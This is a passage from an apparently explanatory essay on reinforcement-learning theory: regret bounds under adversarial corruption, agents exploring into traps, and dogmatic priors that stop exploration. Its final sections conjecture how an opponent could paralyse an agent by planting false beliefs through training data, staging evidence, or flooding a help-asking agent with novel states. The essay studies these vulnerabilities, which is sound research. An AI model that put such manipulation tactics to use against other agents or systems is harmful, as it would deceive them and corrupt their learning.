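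If the agent learned after each episode where every action would have led, the number of episodes it needs would no longer grow exponentially with episode length. But in general the calculations would still be too hard to do efficiently, as Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013.

Jin and colleagues prove that regret can grow smoothly with the opponent's interference. Leaving aside factors for the size of the problem, their bound is roughly √K + C, where K is the number of episodes and C is the total amount by which the transitions in each episode depart from a fixed pattern. Completely changing one step of one episode adds at most 2 to C. If the opponent changes one step in 1% of 10,000 episodes, the bound is at most 100 + 200 = 300, or 0.03 per episode. But if the opponent changes one step in every episode, C can grow in proportion to K, and the bound no longer shows that average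 regret shrinks.

Schlisselberg and colleagues address this case, in which an opponent fully controls a few weak points, such as one vulnerable router in a network. The opponent controls the transitions at the same Λ steps of every episode and can choose the rewards at every step. The algorithm keeps separate records for each way those Λ steps might turn out. Transitions at the other steps follow fixed probabilities, so the agent can still learn them.

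The table shows how the best proven bounds grow with the opponent's control. A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. I have left out other factors. The bound in the third row holds when the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the agent is compared with policies that depend only on the current state.

| What the opponent chooses | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|
| **Rewards** | √K |
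| **Rewards, and transitions with total corruption C** | √K + C |
| **Rewards, and transitions at Λ fixed steps** | √(A^(Λ+1) × K) |
| **All rewards and transitions** | √(A^H × K) |

With two actions, each extra vulnerable step doubles the number of episodes needed to reach the same average regret. Going from 2 vulnerable steps to 19 in a 20-step episode multiplies that number by about 131,000.

An agent that doesn't know which steps are vulnerable can run a copy of the algorithm for each possibility and learn which copy does best. If 2 of 20 steps are vulnerable, that takes 190 copies. The regret then includes a term that grows as K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that K^(2/3) is the best possible rate.

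In all these results, the opponent can spoil an episode but cannot stop the next one from starting normally. If the opponent could push the agent into a state the agent could never leave, the agent would face the Heaven or Hell problem again.

### Exploring into a trap

An agent with no mentor and no resets has to decide how much to explore. One demanding standard, strong asymptotic optimality, requires the agent's prospects to approach the best still available to it, whichever environment it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent meeting this standard has to keep trying everything. Under an assumption about the environment called "No Heaven", the agent eventually gets destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent is one that can no longer reach a state in which it is destroyed. This can leave the agent useless,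 since an autopilot that has no way left to crash a plane probably can't fly it either.

Leike points out that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Once the agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore every trap, in case there is a high reward inside.

### Too cautious to learn

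Caution can also keep an agent from a much larger reward. Suppose the agent at the two doors can earn 0.01 points a round by staying outside, and also considers a third world in which both doors lead to hell. The worst case for going through a door is now zero, even if the agent picks the door by flipping a coin. A maxmin agent therefore stays outside forever and never finds out which world it is in, although heaven would give it 100 times as many points.

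Leike shows that an agent with ordinary probabilities can get stuck in the same way. For any computable policy and any threshold above zero, some starting set of beliefs, called a dogmatic prior, makes the agent follow the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than the threshold. The construction gives every possible environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates.

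Suppose the agent gives the original environments a total probability of 5% and the twins 95%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating from the policy is then worth at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If the policy earns 0.1 a round, the agent keeps following it. The probabilities stay at 5% and 95% because the originals and the twins predict the same observations until the agent deviates.

Such an agent could get stuck with a very bad policy. In one of Leike's examples, the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, but its policy gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. Forcing the agent to explore would free it from this policy but would also expose it to real traps. A very short-sighted agent would not get stuck this way, because it gives no weight to hell in later rounds.

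Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do from food poisoning, though their model does not include this. Such learning might help an agent judge which fears are justified, but only where dangers give some warning.

### Could an opponent paralyse an agent on purpose?

An opponent may benefit when an agent's mistake goes uncorrected. In the market-entry game, for example, the established firm gains if fear of a price war keeps the newcomer out. A newcomer with a dogmatic prior that entry would start a price war would stay out and never learn that the threat was empty.

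Leike's theorem shows that such beliefs can stop an agent from exploring, and that nothing the agent observes while it obeys them will weaken them. The theorem assumes the agent already holds these beliefs, so the idea that an opponent could create them is conjecture. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* suggests training data as a way to plant a different false belief, and an opponent might try the same method here.

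The opponent might also stage evidence. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 a round and initially thinks there is a 1% chance that an opponent ruins everyone who tries something new. It then sees three others ruined after doing so. If each incident was certain under this hypothesis and 10% likely otherwise, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of 91%. Trying something new is now worth at most 0.09, so the agent doesn't try it. An agent that suspects a bluff would be harder to frighten, because an opponent who would never carry out the threat against it is just as likely to stage such incidents.

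A simpler tactic against an agent that asks for help is to trigger its rule for asking as often as possible. For a run of a million rounds with states described by ten numbers, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm sets ε at about 0.285. If each number lies between 0 and 1, four evenly spaced values per number give 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, states, all at least 0.333 apart, which is more than ε. An opponent who can present a new one of these states every round forces the agent to ask every time. The agent stays as safe as its mentor but never acts on its own. With one number instead of ten, ε is 0.001, and the opponent can force only about 1,000 questions for each available action.

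An opponent might be able to do this to a real system, but that is conjecture. The opponent would need enough control over what the agent encounters, and the agent would have to treat the new situations as unfamiliar. An agent with a better sense of which differences matter would ask the mentor less often. If the mentor stopped answering, the agent would have to either wait or act without a precedent, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.
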